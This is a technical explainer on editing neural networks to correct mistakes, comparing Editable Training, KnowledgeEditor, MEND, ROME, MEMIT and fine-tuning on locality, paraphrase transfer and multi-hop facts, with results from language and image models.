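Editable Training, Sinitsin and colleagues' way of preparing a model for later edits, rehearses an edit at every step of ordinary training:

1. Compute the usual loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{base}}$, on a batch of training data.
2. Pick an image and a random target label, and edit the model with up to ten gradient steps. This gives temporary weights $\hat\theta$.
3. Penalize a failed edit. The penalty $\mathcal L_{\text{edit}}=\max(0,\,l_e(\hat\theta))$ uses the quantity $l_e$ from the stopping rule, so it is zero after a successful edit.
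4. Penalize changed predictions elsewhere. The penalty $\mathcal L_{\text{loc}}$ is the average KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on other images.
5. Adjust the original weights $\theta$ to reduce the total, and throw the temporary weights away.

The full objective is

$$\text{Obj}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{base}}(\theta)+c_{\text{edit}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)+c_{\text{loc}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{loc}}(\theta)$$

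where $c_{\text{edit}}$ and $c_{\text{loc}}$ set the weight of the two penalties.

The last step works because the edited weights are a function of the original ones. A one-step edit gives $\hat\theta=\theta-\alpha\nabla l_e(\theta)$, whose derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $I-\alpha\nabla^2 l_e(\theta)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 l_e$ contains the second derivatives of $l_e$. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients layer by layer, can therefore differentiate through the edit to compute how a small change to the original weights would change the damage. Over many rehearsals, training finds weights from which a few gradient steps correct one image and leave the predictions on other images mostly unchanged. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model is trained to be easy to train later.

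Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, even with edits restricted to the third chain. It halved RMSProp's drawdown, from 1.77% to 0.86%, and left test error almost unchanged at 6.31%. Increasing $c_{\text{loc}}$ tenfold lowered drawdown further, to 0.65%, but raised test error to 7.19%. This is a poor tradeoff, since the model makes about 90 more mistakes per 10,000 images before any edits.

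Elastic weight consolidation, which needs no special training beforehand, achieved more than half of the improvement. It penalizes changes to each weight according to how important that weight was for the original task. With RMSProp, it reached a drawdown of 1.24%, although about 2% of the edits failed.

### Real mistakes on ImageNet, and a translation model

Training a large classifier from scratch can take weeks, so Sinitsin and colleagues used Editable Training to fine-tune networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the base loss with a penalty for departing from the original network's predictions. The fine-tuning took less than 48 hours on one consumer graphics card, and each later edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

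With random target labels, preparing an existing part of ResNet-18 reduced drawdown only slightly, from 3.89% to 3.78%. Adding an extra layer near the end of the network, and preparing and editing only that layer, reduced it to 0.57%. Adding the layer with random weights and no preparation gave a drawdown of 9.18%, so the extra layer did not help by itself.

The next experiment corrected real mistakes. It used Natural Adversarial Examples, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. The pre-trained network classified fewer than 1% of them correctly. Each of 1,000 edits paired one of these photographs with its true class.

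| Preparation before the correction | Drawdown | Share of 50,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.54% | 2,270 |
| Distillation only | 1.62% | 810 |
| Editable Training, random labels | 0.314% | 157 |
| Editable Training, other hard photographs | 0.167% | 84 |
| Editable Training, labels of realistic rank | 0.146% | 73 |

Distillation here means training a network to reproduce the original network's predictions, without rehearsing any edits. Distillation alone removed almost two-thirds of the drawdown, so comparing Editable Training only with the unprepared network would exaggerate its benefit. The best version of Editable Training reduced drawdown by a factor of 11 compared with distillation.

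The best version used more realistic labels in rehearsal. When a network misclassifies one of the hard photographs, the right class is usually still among its 100 most probable answers, so the researchers drew rehearsal labels of similar rank. This worked slightly better than rehearsing on 6,500 actual hard photographs, which helps developers who don't yet know which mistakes their model will make.

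Even in the best result, correcting one photograph changed the error count by about 73 in 50,000, presumably upwards in most cases. The correction is worth making if users often send that photograph or others like it, but correcting a rare one could introduce more errors than it fixes.

The translation experiment used a German–English model and measured drawdown in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. One edit changed the ordinary model's score of 34.77 by 0.76 on average. After Editable Training, the change was 0.35, or 0.17 with a smaller learning rate. Sinitsin and colleagues give no result for the ordinary model at the smaller learning rate, so that rate, rather than Editable Training, may explain most of the drop from 0.35 to 0.17. The target translations were sampled from the model itself, which makes them easier to teach than the correction of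 a serious mistranslation.

### What drawdown hides

Drawdown compares two error rates, so it misses damage that is offset by repairs elsewhere. If an edit turns a share $b$ of the test answers from right to wrong (called negative flips) and a share $r$ from wrong to right, drawdown measures only the difference, $b-r$. An edit that breaks 300 of 10,000 answers and repairs 290 has a drawdown of 0.1%, the same as an edit that breaks ten and repairs none. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect drawdown.

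Drawdown is the net rise in error rate after an edit, so the answers an edit repairs offset those it breaks. An edit can't repair more answers than were wrong, so this offset is more limited when the original model is more accurate. The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 6.3%, so a drawdown of 1.77% from one edit means that the edit broke at most about 8% of the answers. The ImageNet network had an error rate of about 31%, so even with a drawdown of 0.146%, an edit could have broken up to about 31% of the answers. The true figure is probably much lower, since Editable Training penalizes changed predictions directly. But Sinitsin and colleagues didn't report it, even though they had defined locality as the share of predictions that change.

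De Cao and colleagues criticized this omission in 2021. They argued that a model's existing predictions are worth preserving in themselves, because companies may have analyzed and tested them at length. They fine-tuned all layers of BART, a small language model, on one changed answer at a time. Accuracy fell by 4.5% of its original value, but the model kept only 67.55% of its earlier answers.

In the fact-checking experiment, BERT could answer only true or false, so every changed answer went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. After fine-tuning, 13.05% of answers had changed, and accuracy had fallen by 2.25% of its original value. If both figures describe the same questions, the average edit broke about 7% of the answers and corrected about 6%. Drawdown counts only the net loss, which is roughly 2%.

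Repairs may also explain some surprisingly good results for large language models. When Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with up to 11 billion weights on single questions, accuracy elsewhere fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. They suspected that the models had not finished learning to answer questions, so each edit also gave them a little more general training. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) objects to measuring locality by the change in accuracy when accuracy is already below 30%, as in much earlier work, and instead checks whether the answers stay the same.

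### KnowledgeEditor

Editable Training has to alter the model before anyone can correct it, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. De Cao and colleagues skipped this step and trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to compute the weight change for each correction. KnowledgeEditor is a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces weights for another network.

KnowledgeEditor reads the question, the old answer and the new answer, and uses them to modify the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. For a weight matrix $W$, the change is

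$$\Delta W=g\,\big(M\odot\nabla_W\ell+B\big)$$

The mask $M$ rescales each entry of the gradient ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry), $B$ adds a shift, and the gate $g$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the change is applied to this matrix. De Cao and colleagues kept the hypernetwork small by building $M$ and $B$ from pairs of vectors instead of predicting every entry separately.

KnowledgeEditor was trained on many example edits to make the new answer likely while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a limit. The limit was tightened by a fifth whenever more than 90% of the edits succeeded. On question answering, 94.65% of the trained editor's edits succeeded in a single update, and the model kept 98.73% of its other answers. Fine-tuning all layers succeeded every time, but the model lost almost a third of its other answers. Fine-tuning only the first layer was a respectable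 compromise, with 98.68% success and 91.43% of other answers kept.

De Cao and colleagues also trained a version that limited how far the weights moved instead of how much the predictions changed. It kept only 46.66% of the answers. Evidently, a small change to the weights can change the outputs a lot, so a limit on distance alone is weak protection.

### MEND

KnowledgeEditor worked on models with about 100 million weights but failed on much larger ones. Mitchell and colleagues designed MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) for models with billions of weights. MEND uses the fact that, for one token, the gradient of a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. If the matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, its gradient has 100 million entries, but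 the two vectors have only 20,000 in total.

MEND's small editor networks take $u$ and $\delta$ and return altered versions, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is $\tilde W=W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$. For any other input, which reaches the layer as some vector $u'$, the layer's output therefore changes by

$$\tilde Wu'-Wu'=-\alpha\,(\tilde u\cdot u')\,\tilde\delta$$

If $\tilde u$ is at a right angle to $u'$, the output doesn't change, just as in the two-weight example. Ordinary fine-tuning has to use $u$ itself, even when other inputs resemble it. MEND can learn to produce a $\tilde u$ that overlaps with paraphrases of the question but very little with other inputs.

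Each training example for MEND contains an edit, a rephrased version $x'_e$ with the new answer $y'_e$, and a random input $x_{\text{loc}}$. MEND applies the edit, and its editor networks then learn to reduce

$$L=-0.1\,\log p_{\text{new}}(y'_e\mid x'_e)+\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The editor networks start by returning the gradient unchanged, so MEND begins as ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it. MEND trains only the editor networks, which avoids the second derivatives that make Editable Training demanding. Training them takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for a model with more than ten billion weights, and each later correction takes a single step.

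Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with fine-tuning that stopped when the new answer became the most likely, and also tried fine-tuning with a KL penalty on other training data. Edit success in the table is averaged over the corrected input and its equivalents, so it combines reliability and generality. They measured damage to the models that continue a text as the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

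| Method | GPT-J (6 billion weights): success | Perplexity rise | T5-XL (2.8 billion): success | distilGPT-2 (82 million): success | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuning + KL | 0.36 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.059 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.595 |
| Editable Training | too much memory | – | too much memory | 0.93 | 0.094 |
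| MEND | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.225 |

On GPT-J, MEND succeeded more often than fine-tuning and did about a quarter as much damage to the rest of the model. Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning reduced the damage but also made it less successful. On distilGPT-2, the smallest model, Editable Training beat MEND on both measures, so MEND's main advantage over Editable Training is that MEND fits into memory on large models.

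### How these methods do in newer tests

MEND's lead over fine-tuning has not held up consistently. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had answered wrongly and corrected the answers one at a time. With Llama-2-7b-chat, MEND succeeded on 94.2% of them under the usual scoring, which supplies the correct earlier tokens while the model produces each next one and cuts the answer off at the right length. When the model had to write the whole answer itself and another language model judged it, MEND's success rate fell to 33.3%, while FT-M, a current version of fine-tuning, reached 61.1%. With Mistral-7b the two were nearly level, at 54.4% for MEND and 56.2% for FT-M. On ZsRE questions, MEND was well ahead with Mistral-7b and well behind with Llama-2.

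The same experiments measured the locality of a single edit. The table gives the scores under the stricter judging. (MEND did not work with Llama-3's architecture.)

| Model and method | Random questions | CounterFact neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M | 84.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, MEND | 89.1% | 64.9% |
| Mistral-7b, FT-M | 94.3% | 76.0% |
| Mistral-7b, MEND | 88.9% | 66.5% |
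| Llama-3-8b, FT-M | 61.0% | 13.8% |

Yang and colleagues describe the side effects of single edits as minor. That fits some of the results on random questions, but it hardly fits the results on neighbors, especially those for fine-tuning on Llama-3-8b. The model doesn't seem to be the cause, because ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that calculates a change to one weight matrix, scored 84.5% on the same neighbors.

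MEND's weakness on neighbors probably comes from its training, which penalizes changes to the model's output only on random inputs. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that these inputs were too easy and suggested harder ones. Models that answer questions about images have the same problem. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), MEND scored 97.23% for locality on text-only questions but 62.81% on unrelated questions about the image used in the edit.

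Researchers still use both methods for comparison, as in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), and still build on MEND. MEND's training goals cover only paraphrases of the new fact, and *PropMEND* (2025) changes them so that edits also reach the fact's consequences. *HiEdit* (2026) keeps the idea of transforming fine-tuning gradients but is designed for long series of edits. The original MEND fails completely in such series because its editor networks were trained on the unedited model's gradients, and each edit moves the model further from that starting point.

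## Does a correction carry over to paraphrases and new viewpoints?

Besides preserving other answers, a fix has to work when the corrected question is reworded, because users rarely repeat it word for word. When developers fine-tune a language model on one wording of a fact, it often fails to give the new answer when the question is worded differently. Training on several wordings helps a great deal. It is harder to get a model to use the new fact wherever it is relevant and nowhere else. The few experiments on images show the same difficulty.

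### One wording

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) made 500 CounterFact edits to LLaDA, an eight-billion-weight model. LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. Most language models instead write from left to right, one token at a time.

Park and Jo used constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much the weights can change, and reported results for the limit that worked best out of several. They compared it with MEMIT, which extends Meng and colleagues' ROME to many facts at once by spreading the calculated change over several layers. MEMIT normally prepares the model only for a completely blank answer, so they also tried a version that prepares it for partly filled answers.

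| Method | Trained wording | Paraphrases | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99% | 28% | 22% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 56% | 19% |
| MEMIT, partly filled answers | 95% | 64% | 18% |

After fine-tuning, LLaDA gave the new answer for almost every edit when prompted with the trained wording, but for little more than a quarter of the paraphrases. LLaDA had to write the answer itself, which is a stricter test than CounterFact's usual comparison of two probabilities. The stricter test also explains the low scores on neighbors, where LLaDA gave the expected answer only about 18% of the time even before the edits. Because LLaDA had so few right answers to lose, those scores are a weak test of locality.

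The constraint may partly explain the poor transfer. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) lists results for single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 87.9% of paraphrases and a constrained version on 48.7%, but the constrained version preserved 70.3% of neighbors, compared with 40.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The one-step formula would predict this, since a smaller weight change alters the answers to all similar questions less, including the answers that should change.

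Even with less constrained fine-tuning, accuracy can be lower on paraphrases than on the trained wordings. Jeong and colleagues tested five fine-tuning methods on 3,000 edits at a time. Two failed to learn most of the edits, while the other three scored at least 99.6% on the trained wordings. On paraphrases, those three scored 87–89% for ZsRE but only 47–68% for CounterFact.

The test prompts explain some of that difference. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) points out that CounterFact's "rephrased" prompts put irrelevant text before the original prompt, as in "Andrey Tcheboharev (9.) What sport does Dave Winfield play?" The Gazi University record does reword its prompt, so not every paraphrase in every version of the dataset follows this pattern. Still, a low CounterFact score may mean that the irrelevant text confused the model, rather than that the model failed to recognize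 a paraphrase.

### Several wordings

The obvious remedy is to train on several wordings of each correction. Gangadhar and Stratos tested this by making 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at once. For each edit, they added 15 paraphrases and then 20 random facts that were supposed to stay the same, for a total of 360,000 training examples.

| Training data | Trained wording | Paraphrases | Neighbors |
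|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Edits and paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Edits, paraphrases and random facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |

Adding the paraphrases raised the paraphrase score by 30 points without lowering the neighbor score. Adding the random facts then almost doubled the neighbor score, though it stayed below the unedited model's 83.5%.

However, each of these "paraphrases" was just the original sentence with a few words from the unedited model in front, such as "The present invention relates". CounterFact's own test prompts have a very similar format, which may explain much of the 30-point gain. On ZsRE, which tests genuine rewordings, the same kind of addition raised the paraphrase score from 91.7% to 98.7%, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 32.9% to 29.9%.

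The full mixture also made GPT-J's free writing repetitive, which none of these scores measure. A measure of its variety fell from 622 to 352. When Gangadhar and Stratos added a loss on random Wikipedia text, variety recovered to 609 and the overall edit score dropped only from 86.5 to 84.8.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained one group of models repeatedly on the same statement in two formats, and the other on 24 varied examples, including restatements, questions with answers, a consequence of the fact, and a contrast with common knowledge.

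The test questions were new to both groups, and some required the model to use the fact. For example, the answer to "How should solid Zorvathine be made liquid?" is "Cool it below −10 °C." O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer twice. The strict grade required the right conclusion, while the lenient grade also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. For models trained on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26–28 points higher than strict ones, so these models could often recite a fact they couldn't apply. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3–4 points.

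More repetition did not help the models apply the facts, even after 192 training steps. But 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact, with no examples of applying it, cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Varying the wording therefore seems to matter more than covering each possible use.

Developers may not need 24 versions. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which trained a Llama model on facts about companies, the benefit began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that paraphrases helped models with seven billion weights or more but slightly harmed those with one billion. In the larger models, repeating one wording improved performance for about 20 exposures and then sharply reduced it, whereas paraphrases sustained the improvement to about 40. Larger batches, which mix more general text into each step, also prevented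 this decline but did little to help the models learn the facts.

A good test of paraphrase training needs wordings that were not in the training data and a control model that had the same amount of training without paraphrases. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) has both, although it concerns instructions to robots, not corrected facts. On one set of tasks, rewording the instructions in ways withheld from training lowered the success rate of a controller called OpenVLA-OFT by 8.0 points. After the controller was trained on other paraphrases, rewording lowered its success rate by 2.0 points, compared with 7.2 for the control. Success on the original instructions fell by 3.2 points after paraphrase training and by 2.8 in the control, so most of that loss came from the extra training rather than the paraphrases.

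### Why the examples leave other answers open

No training set covers every question users might ask. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that corrected examples do not determine how the model will answer the questions left out.

Let $p$ be the distribution of the texts in an edit request and $P_{\theta'}$ the distribution that the edited model produces. The model fits the request perfectly when

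$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p\,\|\,P_{\theta'}\big]=0$$

This condition depends only on texts that can occur under $p$. If a question $z$ never occurs in the request, then $p(z)=0$, and the model's answer to $z$ has no effect on the fit. Two edited models can therefore both fit perfectly and give opposite answers to $z$.

In the two-weight model from earlier, for example, any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ make the correction. These include $(2,-1)$ and $(-7,8)$, which give different outputs for both the neighbor and the unrelated input. Gradient descent ended at $(2,-1)$ because it only added multiples of $a$ to the weights, which leads to the solution nearest the starting point. The training method determined which solution was reached, since the corrected example did not require the nearest one.

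Researchers call such preferences inductive biases. They depend on the original weights, the optimizer, the layers that developers choose to train, and even the learning rate. Ye and colleagues describe three ways to get a better one:

- Train on more of the questions that matter, so that fewer are left open. Paraphrases do this, at the cost of more data and computing.
- Restrict the weight change according to a theory of how the model stores facts, as ROME and MEMIT do.
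- Learn from many practice edits which changes carry over well, as KnowledgeEditor and MEND do.

The argument is correct, but it applies to all learning from examples, and models often generalize well anyway. For example, O'Neill and colleagues' models applied facts in ways their training never demonstrated. The argument does show that a perfect score on the corrected examples guarantees nothing about other inputs, so developers have to test those separately.

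### Other questions about the same subject

MEMIT is a case where a deliberate restriction has an unwanted effect. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Spike Hughes", "originates from" and "London". To change "London" to "Philadelphia", it takes three steps:

1. Use gradient descent to find an internal vector that leads the model to answer "Philadelphia" when it replaces the usual vector at the last token of the subject's name.
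2. Record what several middle layers receive as input at that token. These inputs, called keys, identify the subject.
3. Change the layers' weights so that the keys now produce the new vector, while other keys produce nearly the same outputs as before.

For each weight matrix, the last step has an exact solution:

$$\Delta=RK^\top\big(C_0+KK^\top\big)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the edited subjects, and the columns of $R$ are the desired outputs minus the current ones. $C_0$ summarizes the keys from ordinary text, and including it limits changes to their outputs. The edit changes the output for an input with key $k'$ by $\Delta k'$, which is large mainly when $k'$ resembles an edited key.

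The key mostly reflects the name, because when a sentence begins with "Spike Hughes", a left-to-right model processes the name before it reads whether the sentence is about his origin or his profession. The edit may therefore store the fact that Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia, or it may only make the model answer "Philadelphia" after his name, and either result would satisfy the request.

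Ye and colleagues measured how often an edited model follows the cruder rule. They used EVOKE, a set of deliberately false edits that draws on CounterFact and RippleEdits, and made one edit at a time. Some test prompts asked a different question about the same subject, such as Hughes's profession, and others asked the same question about another subject, such as where Max Mosley is from. The table shows how often the model gave the edit's new answer a higher probability than the correct one.

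| Model | Prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same subject | 2.2% | 72.9% | 88.2% |
| | Other subject | 10.4% | 18.3% | 92.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Same subject | 2.4% | 70.3% | 99.8% |
| | Other subject | 16.2% | 21.2% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Same subject | 6.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| | Other subject | 13.8% | 18.6% | 93.1% |

After a MEMIT edit, the models ranked the new answer above the correct one on 70–75% of the other questions about the same subject. CounterFact's neighbor prompts would detect almost none of these errors, because they are always about a different subject. The measure compares only two answers, so the models might not have written "Philadelphia" as Hughes's profession, but they no longer ranked "musician" above it.

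Fine-tuning did worse on both kinds of prompt. It used the standard settings of a common software package, and the training data included no random facts to keep other answers from changing. Such facts made a large difference for Gangadhar and Stratos, so these figures probably overstate the damage from careful fine-tuning, but they show what can happen when developers train on the correction alone.

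Some of MEMIT's errors also come from its learning rate, which most researchers had left unchanged. MEMIT searches for its new vector at a rate of 0.5, which is fast but produces vectors far outside the model's normal range. Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama-3.1-8B, this change alone did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT with three extra constraints designed to prevent such errors. Both learning rates satisfied the edit request, so the results differed only in the answers that the request didn't specify.

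### Facts that follow from a correction

If a model is corrected to say that Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia, its answer about the food associated with his home city should change to the cheesesteak. Earlier tests, including the well-known RippleEdits (Cohen et al., 2024), suggested that edited models rarely give such updated answers.

Park and Jo used MEMIT to make 100 edits from RippleEdits to two models, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. They scored only edits that had passed an initial check. The models always gave the new answer when a prompt used another name for the subject. When a question combined the new fact with a second one, they were right 39–45% of the time. On logical consequences (if Ann is Ben's sister, Ben is Ann's brother), they were right only 6–19% of the time. Some of these percentages come from small samples, because not every edit has every kind of test question.

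One cause is the order in which a model processes a question. To name the constituency of the UK's prime minister in a single step, a model has to identify Burnham in its earlier layers and then look up Makerfield in later ones. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ROME edits in later layers often supply the first answer too late for this. Edited models also tended to stop at the first answer, which here would mean replying "Andy Burnham" instead of "Makerfield". A modified method, Redundant Editing, raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 points, a relative gain of 96% (from roughly 16% to 32%), with some loss of locality and natural wording.

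A chat model can combine facts more easily by writing down the first answer. Once "Andy Burnham" is in the text, the model can use all its layers to look up his constituency. Ye and colleagues therefore gave edited models EVOKE's two-step questions as ordinary chat messages, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Another language model graded how well each reply used the new fact from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted the average to a score out of 100. On a sample of 100 replies, the grades agreed closely with those of human raters.

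| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME got full marks on 56.7% of the questions and zero on 24.2%, so it usually used the new fact either correctly or not at all. In 81.3% of its correct replies, it stated the intermediate fact before the final answer. For example, after a MEMIT edit changed the country of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, the model's reply placed the station in Switzerland and then listed that country's four official languages.

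Ye and colleagues conclude that more capable models combine edited facts better. That holds for ROME and MEMIT across these four models, but the models differ in much more than capability. It doesn't hold for fine-tuning, where the smallest model scored higher than both Llama and Mistral.

These results make the older ones look less discouraging, at least for chat models. Tests like RippleEdits usually require the answer as the immediate continuation of a prompt, so they don't show whether the model would reach the right answer if it could write out the steps first. The older results still matter for developers who need short, immediate answers.

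The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two kinds of test use different measures. The older measure in EVOKE counts how often the edit's new answer beats the correct answer to the two-step question, which happened in 28.6% of cases for MEMIT on Qwen3.5-9B. A score of 60.8 for using the new fact is compatible with that figure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the chat format. Ye and colleagues also tried only two-step questions in chat, so it is unclear whether the format reduces errors on other questions about the same subject.

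Fluent replies can also contain new mistakes. The reply about the station placed it in the Swiss canton of Aargau, a detail that was not part of the edit. After another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil, the model described it as a Tamil epic poem. The model had adjusted other facts to suit the new one. That may be reasonable after a deliberately false edit, but after a real correction such invented details would be errors.

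### Similar images

Sinitsin and colleagues also tested whether corrections to an image classifier carry over to similar images. For each of their 1,000 hard photographs, they used another network's internal representations to find the most similar test image. They corrected the classifier on five altered copies of the photograph, then counted how often it gave the corrected class to five altered copies of the similar image. The rate was 86.7% for a network whose training had included practice edits with random labels and 85.9% for one whose practice edits used more realistic labels.

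Both networks had gone through Editable Training, and there is no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, so the figures don't show how well a plain correction would carry over. It is also unclear whether all of this spread was desirable, because the researchers describe no check that the two images belonged to the same class. Networks mistake these photographs for other things, so the image a network finds most similar could easily show what it mistook the photograph for. For example, if a dragonfly looks like a banana to a network, its nearest match might be a real banana. If the correction made the network label that banana "dragonfly", the test would count it as a success.

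Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, compared fine-tuning with a more direct way of changing how a network treats a feature. Suppose a classifier fails to recognize cars with wooden wheels. Their method uses a photo of a car and a copy in which the wheels look wooden. It changes one layer so that the wooden wheels produce the output that the ordinary wheels used to produce:

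$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the layer's inputs where the wooden wheels are, $C$ summarizes its inputs from other images, and the method chooses $\Lambda$ to make the outputs match. As with MEMIT, the change mostly affects inputs that resemble the edited ones. The edit is meant to help with trucks and scooters that have wooden wheels too, although the method uses only a car as its example.

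To test this, the researchers automatically altered one feature at a time in large sets of photographs, such as making wheels wooden or roads snowy. They corrected each classifier on a few images of one class and counted how many of the errors caused by the alterations disappeared. They considered only settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25%.

Both methods fixed many errors in the class used for the correction, even when the new images had a different wood texture. In other classes, rewriting often removed more than 20% of the errors after three examples, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed.

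Ye and colleagues' argument could explain this. A few pictures of cars with wooden wheels, all labeled "car", fit the rule "treat wooden wheels as wheels", but they also fit "anything with wood like this is a car". The labels are the only information fine-tuning gets about which rule is intended. Instead of labels, the rewriting method uses pairs of images that specify which feature should be treated as which. It therefore had better information about the intended rule and also changed the weights differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

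A smaller experiment produced this kind of wrong rule. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, labels many household objects as iPods if someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on them. Using one example, Santurkar and colleagues edited the network to treat the written word as a blank area, which eliminated all the errors in their test. Fine-tuning the later layers fixed many of the errors, but it could also make the network associate the word "iPod" with whatever object was in the training image, or make it worse at recognizing real iPods.

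Researchers corrected a classifier's handling of snowy roads using a single photo of a police van with snow texture pasted over the road. Rewriting reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning did not. Among 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, the number classified correctly fell by only three.

A third approach keeps fine-tuning but limits it to the parts of the network most involved in the mistake. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, did this with filters, the small groups of weights that detect edges, textures and shapes. For each misclassified image, they averaged the absolute size of the loss gradient over the weights in each filter. They compared this average with the filter's usual value, because some filters have large gradients for almost every image. They called a filter "salient" if it was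 among those that differed most from their usual values.

Researchers took one gradient step on each of more than 10,000 misclassified images. Training only the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as training the whole network. For each image, they also checked the ten other misclassified images with the most similar pattern of salient filters. Training the salient filters corrected more of these than training the same number of random or least salient filters.

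This suggests that one correction can repair several mistakes with the same cause. However, the main experiment included only images that the network already got wrong, so it could reveal repairs but no damage. Damage is quite possible because the matching ignores the sign of the gradients. Images of Great Pyrenees that the network mistook for Kuvasz, a similar white dog, matched others with the same error, but also some of Kuvasz mistaken for Great Pyrenees. A step that favors "Great Pyrenees" helps with the first error and makes the second worse.

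### New viewpoints

None of the experiments by Sinitsin, Santurkar, Levin and their colleagues corrected one view of an object and then checked other views of it. Sinitsin and colleagues gave changes of viewpoint as a reason to prefer editing to a lookup table, but their test paired different photographs by overall resemblance, and similar photographs need not show the same object. Santurkar and colleagues varied textures and surroundings, and Levin and colleagues matched images by the filters involved.

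Viewpoint could matter a lot because it determines which features are visible. Levin and colleagues noticed that the beagles and basset hounds their network confused often appeared from a high angle or with their legs out of the picture. Leg length is one of the main differences between the two breeds. If developers correct the network using a side view, it may learn to rely more on the legs, which wouldn't help it identify a dog seen from above.

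A direct test would be to photograph many objects from a range of angles, correct a classifier on one photograph of each, and check its answers on the rest. The test would also need photographs of similar objects from the same angles, such as no-entry signs for a corrected stop sign, to check that the classifier had not started calling every red sign a stop sign. By analogy with paraphrases, a correction should carry over better after training on several views than after repeated training on one, and views close to the corrected one should benefit most.

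## What happens when thousands of corrections are trained in?

Researchers who study model editing long considered fine-tuning a weak way to correct many mistakes, because in their comparisons the model forgot earlier corrections and lost other abilities. Much of this poor performance came from the order in which they presented the corrections. A language model trained on all the corrections together can learn nearly every one, even when there are 100,000, but it may also change almost all its answers to similar questions.

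### One at a time or all together

Researchers usually imagine corrections arriving one by one, so they wrote fine-tuning code that trained on each correction until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* calls this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is breadth-first, takes a step on each example or small batch and makes several passes through the whole set.

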